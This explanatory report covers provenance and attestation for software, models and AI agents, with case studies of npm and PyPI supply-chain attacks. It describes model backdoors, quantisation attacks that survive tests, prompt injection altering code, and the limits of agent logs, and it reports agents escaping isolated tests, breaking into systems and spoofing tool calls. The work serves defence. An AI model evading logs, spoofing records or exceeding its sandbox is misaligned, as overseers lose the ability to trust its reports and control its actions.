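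SLSA provenance has no dedicated fields to record a dataset's licence or whether the dataset contains personal data. In its white paper, Google still doubted that a separate format was necessary. It argued that provenance could carry the supply-chain information and that a model card, the document that usually describes a published model, already held most of the rest. Google added that its view might change.

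A signed bill of materials can still be false. Suppose Acme relies on a supplier's word when it states that its dataset contains no copyrighted text. If the supplier was wrong, Acme's signature is still valid. Anyone can also write a bill of materials for a model they did not make. The G7 group tells authors who have no access to the model's files to enter the model's digest as unknown.

The signature establishes who is responsible for a false claim. CoSAI recommends that customers decide whose claims to trust and stop trusting anyone they catch making false ones. Knowing where each entry came from also helps. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool, kBs-aibom, that examines running AI systems and marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved, with a pointer to the evidence.

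### Atlas: recording a run in trusted hardware

Everything so far relies on the word of whoever runs the training. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, use hardware to reduce that reliance. Their system, built at Intel, is designed for companies that rent computers from a provider they don't fully trust. For each step, such as cleaning data or fine-tuning, it works as follows:

1. A client program hashes every dataset and model that enters the step, and a verification service checks them against earlier records.
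2. The step runs in a virtual machine that Intel's TDX technology isolates from the provider. The hardware supplies evidence of which software is running.
3. The client hashes the outputs and signs a record of the inputs, outputs and software, using a key generated inside the protected environment.
4. It sends the record to a transparency log.

Each record also contains the hash of the record behind every input, so the records form a chain:

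```
R1  clean data    output: dataset a418...
R2  fine-tune     input:  dataset a418..., hash of R1
                  output: weights 6e2b...
R3  evaluate      input:  weights 6e2b..., hash of R2
                  output: test results 83fa...
```

A verifier can start at R3 and work back to R1. If someone changes R1, its hash no longer matches the one in R2.

These records do much the same job as in-toto links, but the prototype stores them in the format of C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which first gained users in photography and journalism. Spoczynski and colleagues mention in-toto only as a possible way to specify who should carry out each step. Their log is Rekor, which they extended to accept the records. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* also describes how to attach a model's record to the content the model generates.

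Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Atlas added less than 8% to training time, mostly for writing the records. Reusing earlier results cut verification time by up to half. The researchers call these tests preliminary and give no detailed measurements.

The figures are of little use for estimating the overhead for a large model. The prototype's hardware evidence comes from Intel CPUs, and Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that it did not yet support GPUs. They also left training across several machines for future work. Their design assumes that the log's operator is honest and the hardware has no known flaws, and it does not cover physical attacks.

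### What hardware attestation would prove

If hardware attestation covered every machine in Acme's training run, the evidence could show that a particular program read a particular dataset, base model and settings file, and produced the weights in `acme-chat`. Nobody would have to repeat the run, so it wouldn't matter that a second run would give different weights. Acme could also keep the dataset secret from both the verifier and the cloud provider.

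| Question | Would attestation answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did this program make these weights from these inputs? | Yes, if the hardware is secure |
| Did someone add data during the run? | Only if the program records or blocks every way of adding it |
| Does the training program contain a backdoor? | No, someone has to review the program |
| Where did the data come from, and may Acme use it? | No |
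| Did someone poison the data beforehand? | No, a poisoned dataset has a digest like any other |

A program in protected hardware could also test the data and sign the result. It might, for instance, confirm that a private dataset contains no documents from a list of banned ones. Laminator, another research system that Spoczynski and colleagues discuss, similarly uses protected hardware to certify properties of models.

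*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proposes using zero-knowledge proofs to show which batches of data and which updates a training run used. This approach still depends on provenance records to establish which datasets the run was allowed to use.

### Fine-tuned copies

If a hospital fine-tunes `acme-chat` on its own documents, the weights change and Acme's signature no longer matches. CoSAI says that whoever modifies a model should sign the result. The hospital's provenance can list `acme-chat` as a dependency, which lets a verifier trace the new model back to Acme and, through Acme's record, to the original base model.

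These links only point back to what a model was made from, so if Acme discovers a backdoor in `acme-chat`, its own records do not show who has built on the model. To find out, someone has to collect other people's records and search them for the model's digest. Google's white paper recommends GUAC, an open-source program that combines supply-chain records into a searchable graph. The graph will not include a copy whose maker published no record.

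### Quantised copies

Many people who run a model on their own computer use a quantised copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save space. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits it needs about 3.5 GB, plus some overhead.

The quantising program divides the weights into small blocks and chooses a scale for each. It then stores every weight as a small whole number, which the computer later multiplies by the scale. With a scale of 0.1, a block might change like this:

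```
original weights     0.21   -0.58    0.33    0.70
stored numbers       2      -6       3       7
weights in use       0.2    -0.6     0.3     0.7
```

The person who makes the copy is often not the model's developer, and their signature would not show that the copy comes from Acme's weights. To check that, someone has to quantise those weights again and compare digests.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied how often this is possible. They looked at the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with models in GGUF, a format for running models locally, 198 of which contained usable files.

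| What was available | Repositories (of 198) |
|---|---|
| Everything needed for an exact rebuild | 0 |
| The original weights and any calibration file | 148 at most |
| The version of the quantising program, in the model's description | 19 |
| A full record of how someone had compiled that program | 0 |

(A calibration file contains statistics on which weights matter most, gathered by running the model on sample text.)

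The zeros arise partly because GGUF has no field for how the quantising program was compiled. Liu and Tsai therefore tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories whose publisher discloses more than most. They reproduced one of the eight using only the published information. After they supplied two missing details, they reproduced seven on an x86 computer and five on an Arm computer.

One missing detail was the recipe, which specifies how precisely to store each part of the model. The label "Q4_K_M" suggests a standard 4-bit recipe, but the publisher had kept parts of some models at higher precision.

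The other was a compiler setting called floating-point contraction, which lets a processor multiply and add in one step, rounding only once. Here is the effect when rounding to three significant digits:

```
two steps:   1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088, rounded to 5.61
             5.61 - 5.60 = 0.0100
one step:    1.23 × 4.56 - 5.60 = 0.0088
```

Such differences can make the program choose a different scale for a block and store different numbers. With default settings, the Arm and x86 computers produced identical files for only one of four formats, but all four matched when contraction was off. Turning it off made no measurable difference to the quality of the one model tested. A proposal to turn contraction off by default in llama.cpp, which most of these tools build on, was still open in September 2026.

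The eighth file came from an older version of llama.cpp that adapts to the processor it is compiled on. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, but none reproduced the file. They also failed to recreate a calibration file from the same text. Using their own version changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up its weights. Publishers therefore need to supply the calibration file itself.

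Their remedy is for whoever quantises a model to sign a manifest like this one:

```
output              acme-chat-Q4_K_M.gguf    sha256 c90d...
original weights                             sha256 6e2b...
calibration file                             sha256 17fe...
other components    tokenizer, chat template
recipe              <precision of each part>
environment         <program version, compiler, processor, contraction off>
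```

Independent parties would repeat the quantisation and publish signed results in a transparency log, so that ordinary users would not have to repeat it themselves. SLSA provenance already has fields that could hold this information, but an agreed profile would have to require it.

The match has to be exact. When Liu and Tsai allowed for the small differences between honest rebuilds, an attacker could change up to about 0.2% of the weights undetected, or some 2 million weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They also made a few small, targeted changes that passed all their statistical tests but caused the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

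Checking a random sample of blocks would not help much either. If an attacker has altered m of N blocks, a verifier who rebuilds k of them at random finds at least one altered block with a probability of at least:

```
1 - e^(-km/N)
```

A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million of the larger blocks that GGUF uses. If 100 blocks were altered, the verifier would need to rebuild about 810,000 to have a 95% chance of detecting at least one of them. If only one were altered, the verifier would need to rebuild 95% of the model for the same chance.

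Even an exact match shows only that the copy is faithful to the original. Liu and Tsai point to an attack called Mind the Gap, in which someone prepares a full-precision model that misbehaves only after quantisation. An honest rebuild of that model would reproduce the malicious copy exactly, and every digest in the manifest would match.

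## Can the same records cover the work of AI agents?

Suppose an AI agent wrote commit `5c0d...`, from which Acme built its inference server. (An agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step and carries it out with tools, such as a file editor or a web browser.) The SLSA provenance would look the same as if a person had written the commit. It records the commit and the workflow that built the image, but not the model, prompt, tools or session that produced the change. SLSA's Source track can show that people approved the change, but not how the agent produced it.

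Acme would need the missing information if it learned that a tool its agents used was malicious and wanted to find every commit they made with it. An SBOM wouldn't list the tool, because it is not part of the product. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, can also change the code without leaving any sign of the cause in the commit. Acme could question a human author, but Kainan and Hershman point out that there is nobody to ask once an agent's session ends. They cite Google's chief executive, who wrote in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it.

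### Agentic process evidence

Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells a registry of the kind their design relies on. They propose two linked records. A session log covers one run of an agent and contains the prompts, the model's reasoning, its replies, and its tool calls with their results. Process evidence is an in-toto Statement that ties the logs to their outcome, usually a commit. For `5c0d...` it might contain:

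```
subject              commit 5c0d... in acme/inference-server
predicate type       <agentic process evidence, version 0.1>
predicate
  process type       code-development
  harness            <coding program and version>
  model              <model requested, model used>
  session logs       session-1.json    sha256 2f6c...
                     session-2.json    sha256 91d0...
  tools              Read, Write, list_routes
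  context            guidelines.md     sha256 ab37...
  owner              ada@acme.example
  reviewers          ada@acme.example
  result             COMPLETED
```

A collector attached to the harness, the software that runs the model and its tools, gathers the logs and signs the Statement. Neither the agent nor the reviewer signs anything, so the `reviewers` field only names a person. In Kainan and Hershman's example, the reviewer is also the owner, whereas SLSA's Source level 4 would require a second person.

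Before Acme merges or deploys the change, a gate checks the signature, the commit and the digest of every log. It then compares the fields with Acme's policy, which might require the model to be on an approved list. Checking a rule written in ordinary language, such as "follow the architecture guidelines", requires something that can interpret the logs. Another language model could do this and put its verdict in a second signed Statement, but the verdict may be wrong.

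A change could bypass the gate because GitHub lets it through if a required check was skipped, so the check has to fail outright when evidence is missing. Developers also often rewrite their commits before merging, which changes the commits' digests. Kainan and Hershman therefore prefer evidence tied to the commit on the main branch, but a gate that runs before the merge needs evidence earlier.

Kainan and Hershman do not report running the system, and their sample records are only illustrations. In one, the agent reports that it added a feature to a file, but the log's digest for the finished file is `e3b0...`, the SHA-256 digest of an empty file. The digest is presumably a placeholder, but a signature on such a log would still be valid. They concede that a signature does not show that the claims are true or that the record includes every relevant fact.

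### Deciding what each record can prove

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* starts from the decision the evidence is meant to support, such as whether to deploy an image. It treats SLSA provenance, test reports and bills of materials as inputs to that decision. Each source of evidence has a profile, which the agent cannot edit, listing what that source can establish. A test program, for instance, cannot establish that a person approved the release.

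Suppose Acme's policy for deploying image `b7e2...` has three requirements:

```
required            built from 5c0d...    tests passed    human approved

evidence            what it claims                     what its profile allows
SLSA provenance     built from 5c0d...                 built from 5c0d...
test report         tests passed, human approved       tests passed
```

The gate rejects the whole test report because it contains claims that its profile does not allow, so two requirements remain open. Evidence must also match the exact artifact and the policy in force, and a passing result cannot override a failing one for the same claim.

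The gate records its decision in a gate receipt (unrelated to a SCITT receipt), which lists the evidence it accepted and rejected, the approvals and the reasons. Just before deployment, the system checks that the artifact, policy and approval have not changed. Without this check, someone could get approval for one image and deploy another.

The design also grades checks by how independent they are, from an agent checking its own work (lowest) to a separate organisation checking it (highest). A second language model call does not count as an independent authority just because it uses a different prompt or model. This would limit how much weight Acme could give to a model that reads another model's session logs.

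In the paper's design, each piece of evidence carries its own digest, signature or attestation, and the gate produces the receipt, so no single signer covers everything. Public code implements the rules and includes tests of valid and invalid cases. Nobody has yet shown the rules working in a live coding agent or measured whether they reduce defects. According to the paper, a gate can still reach a false decision if someone compromises the services that supply profiles and approvals, or if an authorised person gives a dishonest approval.

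### The SCITT drafts on agents

Other proposals concern actions that may never produce a commit, such as a payment. They would record these actions in SCITT logs.

*A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) describes a record made before an AI agent acts. The record, called a Permit, contains a decision to allow, deny or challenge a request and is tied to the request's exact bytes. If Acme's agent gets a Permit to pay a supplier £500, that Permit does not match a request to pay £5,000.

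A Permit does not show whether the payment happened. Three drafts describe records of what an agent did: *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026), and *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman).

| | Emirdag | Mih | Toraman |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to make a record | After an action with real consequences, such as a payment or contract | After every verdict, including blocked and denied actions, errors and timeouts | After each action |
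| What it says about the result | The outcome, with digests of the outcome and of each tool call | The verdict, the checks applied, and whether anyone observed the effect | The verdict, the level of risk, and whether the action is reversible |
| What it says about authority | The operator, and optionally the person or company the agent acts for | Whether a human was involved | Whether the agent acted for a person, a service or a policy, and any approval |
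| Who signs | The agent's operator | The party that makes the record; signatures are optional | Whoever issues the record |
| How records connect | A numbered chain of hashes | Later records can refer to earlier ones | A numbered chain of hashes |

Mih's record separates an attempt from its result. If the agent sends a payment order and the bank has not replied, the record can show only that the agent sent it. If the bank later confirms or reverses the payment, that goes in a new record. Mih also wants records of refusals, because a log of only successful actions can't show that the safeguards ever stopped anything. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, another draft on the IETF list from July 2026, is about refusals.

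All three drafts record digests of sensitive inputs instead of the inputs themselves. As with Rekor's entries, an outsider may be able to guess a value, such as a payment amount, and confirm it from the digest. Toraman's draft therefore allows a keyed hash, so that only someone with the key can check a guess.

These are all individual submissions, and the SCITT working group had adopted none of them by July 2026. Mih's latest version, dated 24 November, was still an individual draft. Emirdag's draft expired on 15 October, and no newer version seems to have replaced it. The version of the refusal draft on the July list dated from January, and Internet-Drafts are valid for at most six months.

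It isn't clear which group would take on the work. Slides from the July IETF meeting mention a "flurry of interest" and list three options for the working group: wind down, rewrite its charter, or keep a list of uses that other groups could develop. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) had requested a separate session on auditing agents, but the IETF declined it on 6 July.

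The same slides report that seven parties had tested their agent records against each other. Each had devised its own rules for turning a record into bytes and an identifier. One team found that it had to hash the identifier's bytes, not its hexadecimal text. The tests showed that different programs could compute the same digest for a record and verify its signatures. This is useful, but it does not show that the record is accurate.

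Regulation explains some of the interest. Emirdag maps the records to the EU AI Act's logging rules, and the July slides treat those rules as enforceable from 2 August 2026. But according to Kainan and Hershman, the amended Act applies the logging rules only to high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 at the earliest, and does not define a format for an agent's session log.

### What if the operator's own record is wrong?

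Suppose Acme's agent handles an invoice, and Acme's software makes these records:

```
record 0    read the invoice         previous: none
record 1    paid £500                previous: hash of record 0
record 2    emailed the supplier     previous: hash of record 1
```

As in Atlas, the hashes would expose a later change or deletion. Acme could rebuild the chain and sign it again, but any originals it had registered in an independent log would still be there.

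The chain and the log don't help if the records were wrong from the start. If the software records £50 instead of £500, the signature, chain and log receipt are all still valid. If it never records the payment, the email becomes record 1 and the numbering has no gap. Emirdag wants outsiders to be able to detect omissions, but sequence numbers reveal only records that existed and later disappeared. Toraman's draft states that a receipt does not show that the inputs were true or complete, or that the agent did nothing outside the monitored area, and it forbids anyone using the format from implying otherwise. A section titled "Absence is not a negative claim" appears in the longer August revision, *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026).

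An honest operator's record may also be misleading, because the agent can influence what goes into it. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from isolated tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face. The investigators found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

Kainan and Hershman propose keeping the logs and signing key out of the agent's reach. The collector could be a proxy for the agent's calls to models and tools. This makes it harder for the agent to rewrite its history, but the proxy misses any call that doesn't pass through it. Acme also controls the proxy, so an outsider still has to trust Acme.

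Emirdag gives the log to an independent custodian with no financial interest in the agent's behaviour. But the operator still captures and signs each record, so the custodian can protect only what it receives. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) also require the service that prepares and signs the records to be independent. They argue that an agent's own records cannot, by themselves, give outsiders evidence that its operator is unable to deny.

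They also want the services that an agent uses to keep their own records. In the invoice example, the bank would have a record of the £500 payment whatever Acme's software recorded. A shared identifier would let an auditor match the two records and find the discrepancy. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user, a booking agency and an airline each had an agent involved. Records from all three agents could show which one departed from the request.

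This seems the most promising way to find omissions, because the bank or airline has its own reasons to keep accurate records. It works only for actions that reach an outside service, and only if that service cooperates. A shared identifier also makes it easier to follow a user's activity from one service to another.

Hardware attestation, which Atlas uses for training runs, could also show which software recorded an agent's actions, though that software may still have missed an action. The hardware evidence also has to be recent. In a test described in the July slides, an agent's record passed every check, but the hardware report failed because it did not answer the verifier's latest random challenge. The record was still genuine, but the verifier could no longer accept the claim that it was made on trusted hardware.

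Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design would not help if a service refused to record what happened or if all the operators colluded. It also does not address whether the model behind the agent has the right goals.

Missing records are easier to detect for code than for payments. A gate that receives commit `5c0d...` can reject it if no process evidence exists, because the commit shows that someone did work. If an agent makes a payment and nobody records it, the gate has nothing to check. Even for code, the gate cannot detect that a third session contributed to the commit if the evidence lists only two.

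## How did attackers publish malware with valid provenance?

From late 2024 onwards, attackers published malware with genuine attestations. They got a project's own release workflow to sign the malware, either by inserting code into the build or by taking over an account that could start the workflow.

### The TanStack attack

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages to npm, two of each, within six minutes. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the attacker had to combine three weaknesses:

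1. TanStack had a workflow that measured the size of its packages when someone proposed a change. It used `pull_request_target`, a trigger that runs a workflow with the main repository's privileges even if the proposal comes from a stranger. The attacker proposed a change containing malicious code, and the workflow ran it.
2. The malicious code put altered files into the repository's cache, which the release workflow also used. The release workflow looked up its cached files under a name that anyone could compute from a public file, so the attacker knew where to put them.
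3. The release workflow later restored these files and ran them. It had permission to request an OIDC token, which npm's trusted publishing requires. The attacker's code copied the token from the memory of the program running the workflow, and used it to publish to npm directly.

TanStack had tried to limit the size-measuring job to read-only access because the job ran strangers' code, but GitHub's permissions did not cover the cache.

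| Time on 11 May (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:49 | The attacker proposes a change to TanStack's code |
| 11:29 | GitHub saves the poisoned cache |
| 11:31 | The attacker replaces the proposal with an empty one and closes it |
| 19:15 | A maintainer accepts an unrelated fix, which starts the release workflow |
| 19:20:39 | npm receives the first malicious versions |
| 19:20:47 | The workflow run ends in failure |
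| 19:26:14 | npm receives more malicious versions from a second run |
| 19:26:20 | The second run ends in failure |
| About 19:50 | An outside researcher reports the attack |

The release workflow never reached its own publishing step, because the project's tests failed first. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, reproduces the provenance of one malicious package. In simplified form, it contains:

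```
repository    TanStack/router
workflow      release.yml, branch main
builder       <GitHub-hosted runner>
run           25691781302, attempt 1
```

Every line is accurate and the signature is valid, so a verifier who compared these values with the expected ones would have accepted the package. Fulcio's certificate identifies a workflow but not a step within it, so code that ran during the tests could get the same certificate as the real publishing step.

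The signatures worked as designed, but TanStack's build setup failed to keep a build that ran a stranger's code separate from a build that could publish. TanStack could have let only a small, separate job that ran none of the project's code request the token. The malware would then have had no token to steal, although it could still have altered the files that the publishing job later signed.

The malware stole passwords and keys from computers that installed the packages, then used them to publish infected versions of other packages the victims maintained. By the end of the day, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages, plus some on PyPI. The infected packages included the AI company Mistral AI's official TypeScript library, the search engine OpenSearch's official JavaScript library, and 57 packages from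 the automation company UiPath. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) advises anyone who installed an affected TanStack version that day to treat the computer as compromised.

### Did the packages reach SLSA Build level 3?

The security company StepSecurity detected the attack, and its employee Kurmi wrote that the packages had valid "SLSA Build Level 3" attestations. Unit 42 repeated this. SLSA's maintainers replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, and that a level 3 platform would have prevented the attack.

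TanStack's build did not meet SLSA Build Level 3, and valid provenance does not by itself establish that level. TanStack's records list an ordinary GitHub-hosted runner as the builder, and GitHub claims only level 2 for its attestations unless the build uses a reusable workflow. Level 3 also requires the platform to keep signing credentials away from build steps, but here code inside the build signed the provenance.

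The claim that level 3 would have prevented the attack is true almost by definition, since one of its isolation rules forbids cache poisoning. But a platform described as level 3 might not follow that rule in practice. TanStack's workflows shared one cache across the repository, so a reusable workflow that restored this cache would presumably have received the poisoned files too. SLSA's maintainers concede that GitHub's route to level 3 only moves trust to whoever controls the reusable workflow.

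They make other concessions that matter more:

- The unsafe trigger is outside SLSA's scope. An attacker could use it to steal publishing credentials even if every build had its own cache.
- Checking for the expected builder would not have helped, because the builder, repository and workflow were all the expected ones.
- If an attacker controls the code inside a trusted build, the provenance can be accurate and the package still malicious. No policy that looks only at the provenance can detect this.

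Isolation would therefore have blocked this attacker's route, but not every way to run code in TanStack's release workflow. For example, a malicious dependency that the workflow downloaded afresh could have run code there without using the cache.

Unit 42 also blames TanStack's trusted-publishing settings, which it describes as trusting the whole repository instead of one workflow on a protected branch. A narrower setting would not have stopped this attack, because the stolen token came from `release.yml` on the main branch, which such a setting would have allowed.

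### The earlier attack on Ultralytics

Unit 42 calls the TanStack packages the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance, and Kurmi calls the malware the first documented npm worm to produce valid attestations. Attackers had published malware with valid attestations on PyPI 17 months earlier.

In December 2024, attackers released four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. Socket, a security company, says the malware mined cryptocurrency and the first two versions came from a poisoned GitHub Actions cache, as in the TanStack case. Ultralytics' chief executive said the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, which helped build PyPI's attestations, replied that the compromised packages had valid attestations. The attackers had used the workflow that the signing was meant to identify, so they did not need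 to bypass it.

The attackers uploaded the other two versions with a stolen API token, a long-lived password for automated uploads. Nesbitt notes that these versions had no attestations, so investigators could distinguish them from the versions published through the workflow. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) also says that attestations made it possible to audit the attack. The attestations did not keep the malware off PyPI, but they showed that replacing the stolen token would not be enough, because some of the malicious releases had come through the workflow.

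### Stolen accounts and malicious source code

In three later attacks, the malicious code was in the project's own repository, so even a build platform that met every level 3 rule would have produced accurate provenance for it.

On 1 June 2026, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add malicious commits to several repositories, outside the history that reviewers check. The attacker then started the repositories' workflows, which published at least 32 packages with valid provenance. According to Unit 42, these versions together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week.

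On 4 August, an attacker hijacked the GitHub account behind keyv, a package that helps programs cache data and is downloaded about 127 million times a week. The attacker put malicious code on the main branch and made a release. Brad LaPorte of the security company Morphisec reports in a commentary for SC Media that the malware reached more than 1,280 packages within hours. It spread partly through computers that build software, because they install many packages and often hold passwords for publishing others.

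The GHAPPIER attack on 9 September was smaller, but the security company CloudSEK has reconstructed it in detail. Infosecurity Magazine summarises its report. The attacker targeted `dforge-mcp`, a package that runs a server for the Model Context Protocol, through which AI models use outside tools. The attacker could already push code to the main branch, and changed three lines so that any push would start the release workflow. Fourteen minutes later, the attacker rewrote the workflow so that it could publish without a person present.

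The malicious version was the latest release for about 36 minutes. Its attestation is still in Sigstore's public log and identifies the attacker's commit. With trusted publishing, permission to change the code was enough to publish it. CloudSEK found that the attacker had not exploited any flaw in GitHub, npm or the package.

### A repository name that changed hands

Researchers at Bloom Security found a way to publish packages through npm's trusted publishing without touching the project's code or accounts. According to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, npm recorded a package's trusted repository only by name, such as `acme/parser`. The OIDC token also includes the permanent number GitHub gives each repository, but npm did not check it.

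Suppose Acme renames its account to `acme-labs` but leaves the npm setting unchanged. An attacker could register `acme`, create a repository called `parser`, and add a workflow with the expected file name. npm would then accept the attacker's releases of Acme's package. GitHub permanently reserves some heavily used names, but Bloom counted more than 1,500 packages whose old repository names anyone could still claim.

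Bloom tested the attack on its own package, and the release had valid provenance from the new repository. It is not known whether anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

Help Net Security suggests checking that a package's provenance lists the project's real repository. This works if the user knows that Acme's code is now at `acme-labs/parser`. A user who still expects `acme/parser` would accept the malicious release, because the attacker now owns that name. Comparing the repository's permanent number would expose the attack in both cases.

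### LiteLLM and the missing attestations

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs use many AI models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI. The attack began with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build pipeline. GitLab's *Pipeline security lessons from March supply chain incidents* (2026) describes how attackers had moved 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub Action to malicious code five days earlier. That code stole credentials from pipelines that used Trivy, including LiteLLM's PyPI token.

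None of the published accounts says whether the malicious LiteLLM versions had attestations, but those versions almost certainly did not. A PyPI publish attestation shows that a release came through a trusted publisher, according to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attackers seem to have bypassed the project's official workflows and uploaded the files directly. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing only after the attack.

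LiteLLM's genuine releases had probably lacked attestations too. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* traces the theft to a pipeline on CircleCI, which PyPI does not accept as a trusted publisher. Users would therefore have had no reason to suspect a release without attestations. The two malicious versions would have stood out if every earlier release had included one.

People downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI reports that 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and removal, while LiteLLM reports about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably better because it comes from the registry's own timeline.

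### Which controls would have helped?

| What the attacker controlled | Requiring provenance | Isolated builds | Two-person review of source | Rebuilding from source | Waiting three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The workflow (TanStack, first Ultralytics releases) | No | Yes | No | Yes | If someone finds the malware in time |
| An account or the source code (Red Hat, keyv, GHAPPIER) | No | No | Yes | No | If someone finds the malware in time |
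| An old repository name (npm flaw) | Only if the user checks the current name or number | No | Only if the review must come from the real repository | Yes, from the real repository | If someone finds the malware in time |
| A publishing token (LiteLLM, later Ultralytics releases) | Yes, if genuine releases have it | No | No | Yes | If someone finds the malware in time |

The two-person rule in SLSA's Source level 4 addresses the stolen accounts. It would also cover the release workflow change in the GHAPPIER case, because the workflow is a file in the repository. But verifiers have to require evidence of the review as well as build provenance. A package with a single maintainer cannot meet the rule, because there is nobody else to give the second approval.

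In the TanStack, Ultralytics and LiteLLM cases, the repository's official code was clean and only the published package was malicious. An independent party who built the same commit on separate machines would not have used the poisoned cache or the stolen token. SLSA's maintainers say users can either download such a rebuilder's version instead of the original or compare the two. An exact comparison works only if the build is reproducible, but a rougher one would have been enough for TanStack. Kurmi found that the malicious version of one package had 124 files, up from 101 in a clean version, and was nearly four times the size.

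After the attack, LiteLLM similarly compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with their corresponding commits, and all of them matched. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* points out that anyone who had reviewed LiteLLM's code on GitHub and assumed that the package matched it would have been wrong. In the Red Hat, keyv and `dforge-mcp` cases, rebuilding the package would have reproduced the malware.

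Alerts can shorten an attack even if they don't prevent it. TanStack had no alerts for its own releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. SLSA's maintainers suggest an alert whenever a failed workflow run publishes a package, and note that standard verification tools don't check a run's status. The provenance includes the run's number, so a registry could look up the status. It would have to do this after the upload, because npm received the first malicious versions eight seconds before the run failed.

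TanStack considers it lucky that the tests failed. A more careful attacker would have left the tests working and not set off the alert. For GHAPPIER, CloudSEK recommends an alert when someone changes what starts a release workflow. That would have given the maintainer 14 minutes to react before the workflow could publish.

Waiting before installing new versions is the only control in the table that could help with all four kinds of attack, because it does not depend on how the attacker got in. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version automatically. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because it used fixed versions of its dependencies. Python's main installers can now ignore releases less than, say, three days old.

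Delaying updates also holds back urgent security fixes, so PyPI recommends combining the delay with a scanner that identifies them. Two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for security updates by default. Waiting works only if someone else finds the malware before the delay ends. TanStack's attacker broke the tests, and *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* argues that the LiteLLM malware might have gone unnoticed for days or weeks if it hadn't had a bug.

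### What GitHub and npm changed

GitHub owns npm, so it could change both the build platform and the registry. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) describes changes that GitHub made between March and July 2026. The company made a further change to trusted publishing in October.

| Change | What it would hinder | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's standard step for fetching code refuses strangers' code under commonly abused triggers | The first stage of the TanStack attack | Yes |
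| Workflows started by untrusted triggers can read the cache but not write to it | The second stage of the TanStack attack | Yes |
| Version 12 of the npm client does not run install scripts, or fetch dependencies from Git or other web addresses | Malware that runs during installation, as in the TanStack and keyv attacks | Yes |
| Dependabot waits three days before proposing a new version | Rapid spread of any malicious release | Yes |
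| npm blocks publishing from important accounts for 72 hours after a change of email address or use of a recovery code | Takeover of an npm account | Yes |
| Trusted-publishing settings expire after 48 hours unless a successful release confirms them | Takeover of an old repository name | Yes |
| Administrators can limit who may start workflows, and how | Misuse of a release workflow | No |
| Staged publishing holds each release until a maintainer approves it with two-factor login | Releases from a hijacked workflow | No |

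The new cache rule closes the route that the TanStack attacker used. It would not have affected the attack on keyv, which came a week after Ose and Steindler's post and started with a stolen account. The change to install scripts would not have stopped GHAPPIER, whose malware ran when someone started the server.

The fix for repository names may be incomplete. A package's first successful release now ties its settings to the repository's permanent identity, but GitHub did not say in its statement whether this applies to existing settings. Bloom says that npm's trusted publishing from GitLab has the same weakness.

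Staged publishing is the strongest of these changes against hijacked workflows, because the workflow can't publish without approval. TanStack had complained in its postmortem that trusted publishing doesn't include a review of each release. With staged publishing, the stolen token would have produced 84 releases waiting for approval, which a maintainer would probably have noticed. But InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) points out that projects have to opt in, and that few of the strongest protections are in general use.

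InfoQ also reports that programmers disagree about whether GitHub chose the right approach. Critics want authors to sign packages with their own keys, as Linux distributions do, and complain that npm has rejected such proposals for a decade. Requiring a signature from a key kept off GitHub would have stopped the TanStack attacker, who had no access to the maintainers' computers. The key would not help if the build system held it, or if malware on the maintainer's computer could use it. One defender of GitHub's approach argued that Linux distributions are safer mainly because fewer people can publish and updates take time to reach users.

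The 72-hour freeze also drew criticism. One programmer described paying eight dollars for the expired email domain of a package's only author, which would have allowed the programmer to reset the author's password. An author who no longer reads email at that address would not see a warning sent there, either during the freeze or afterward.

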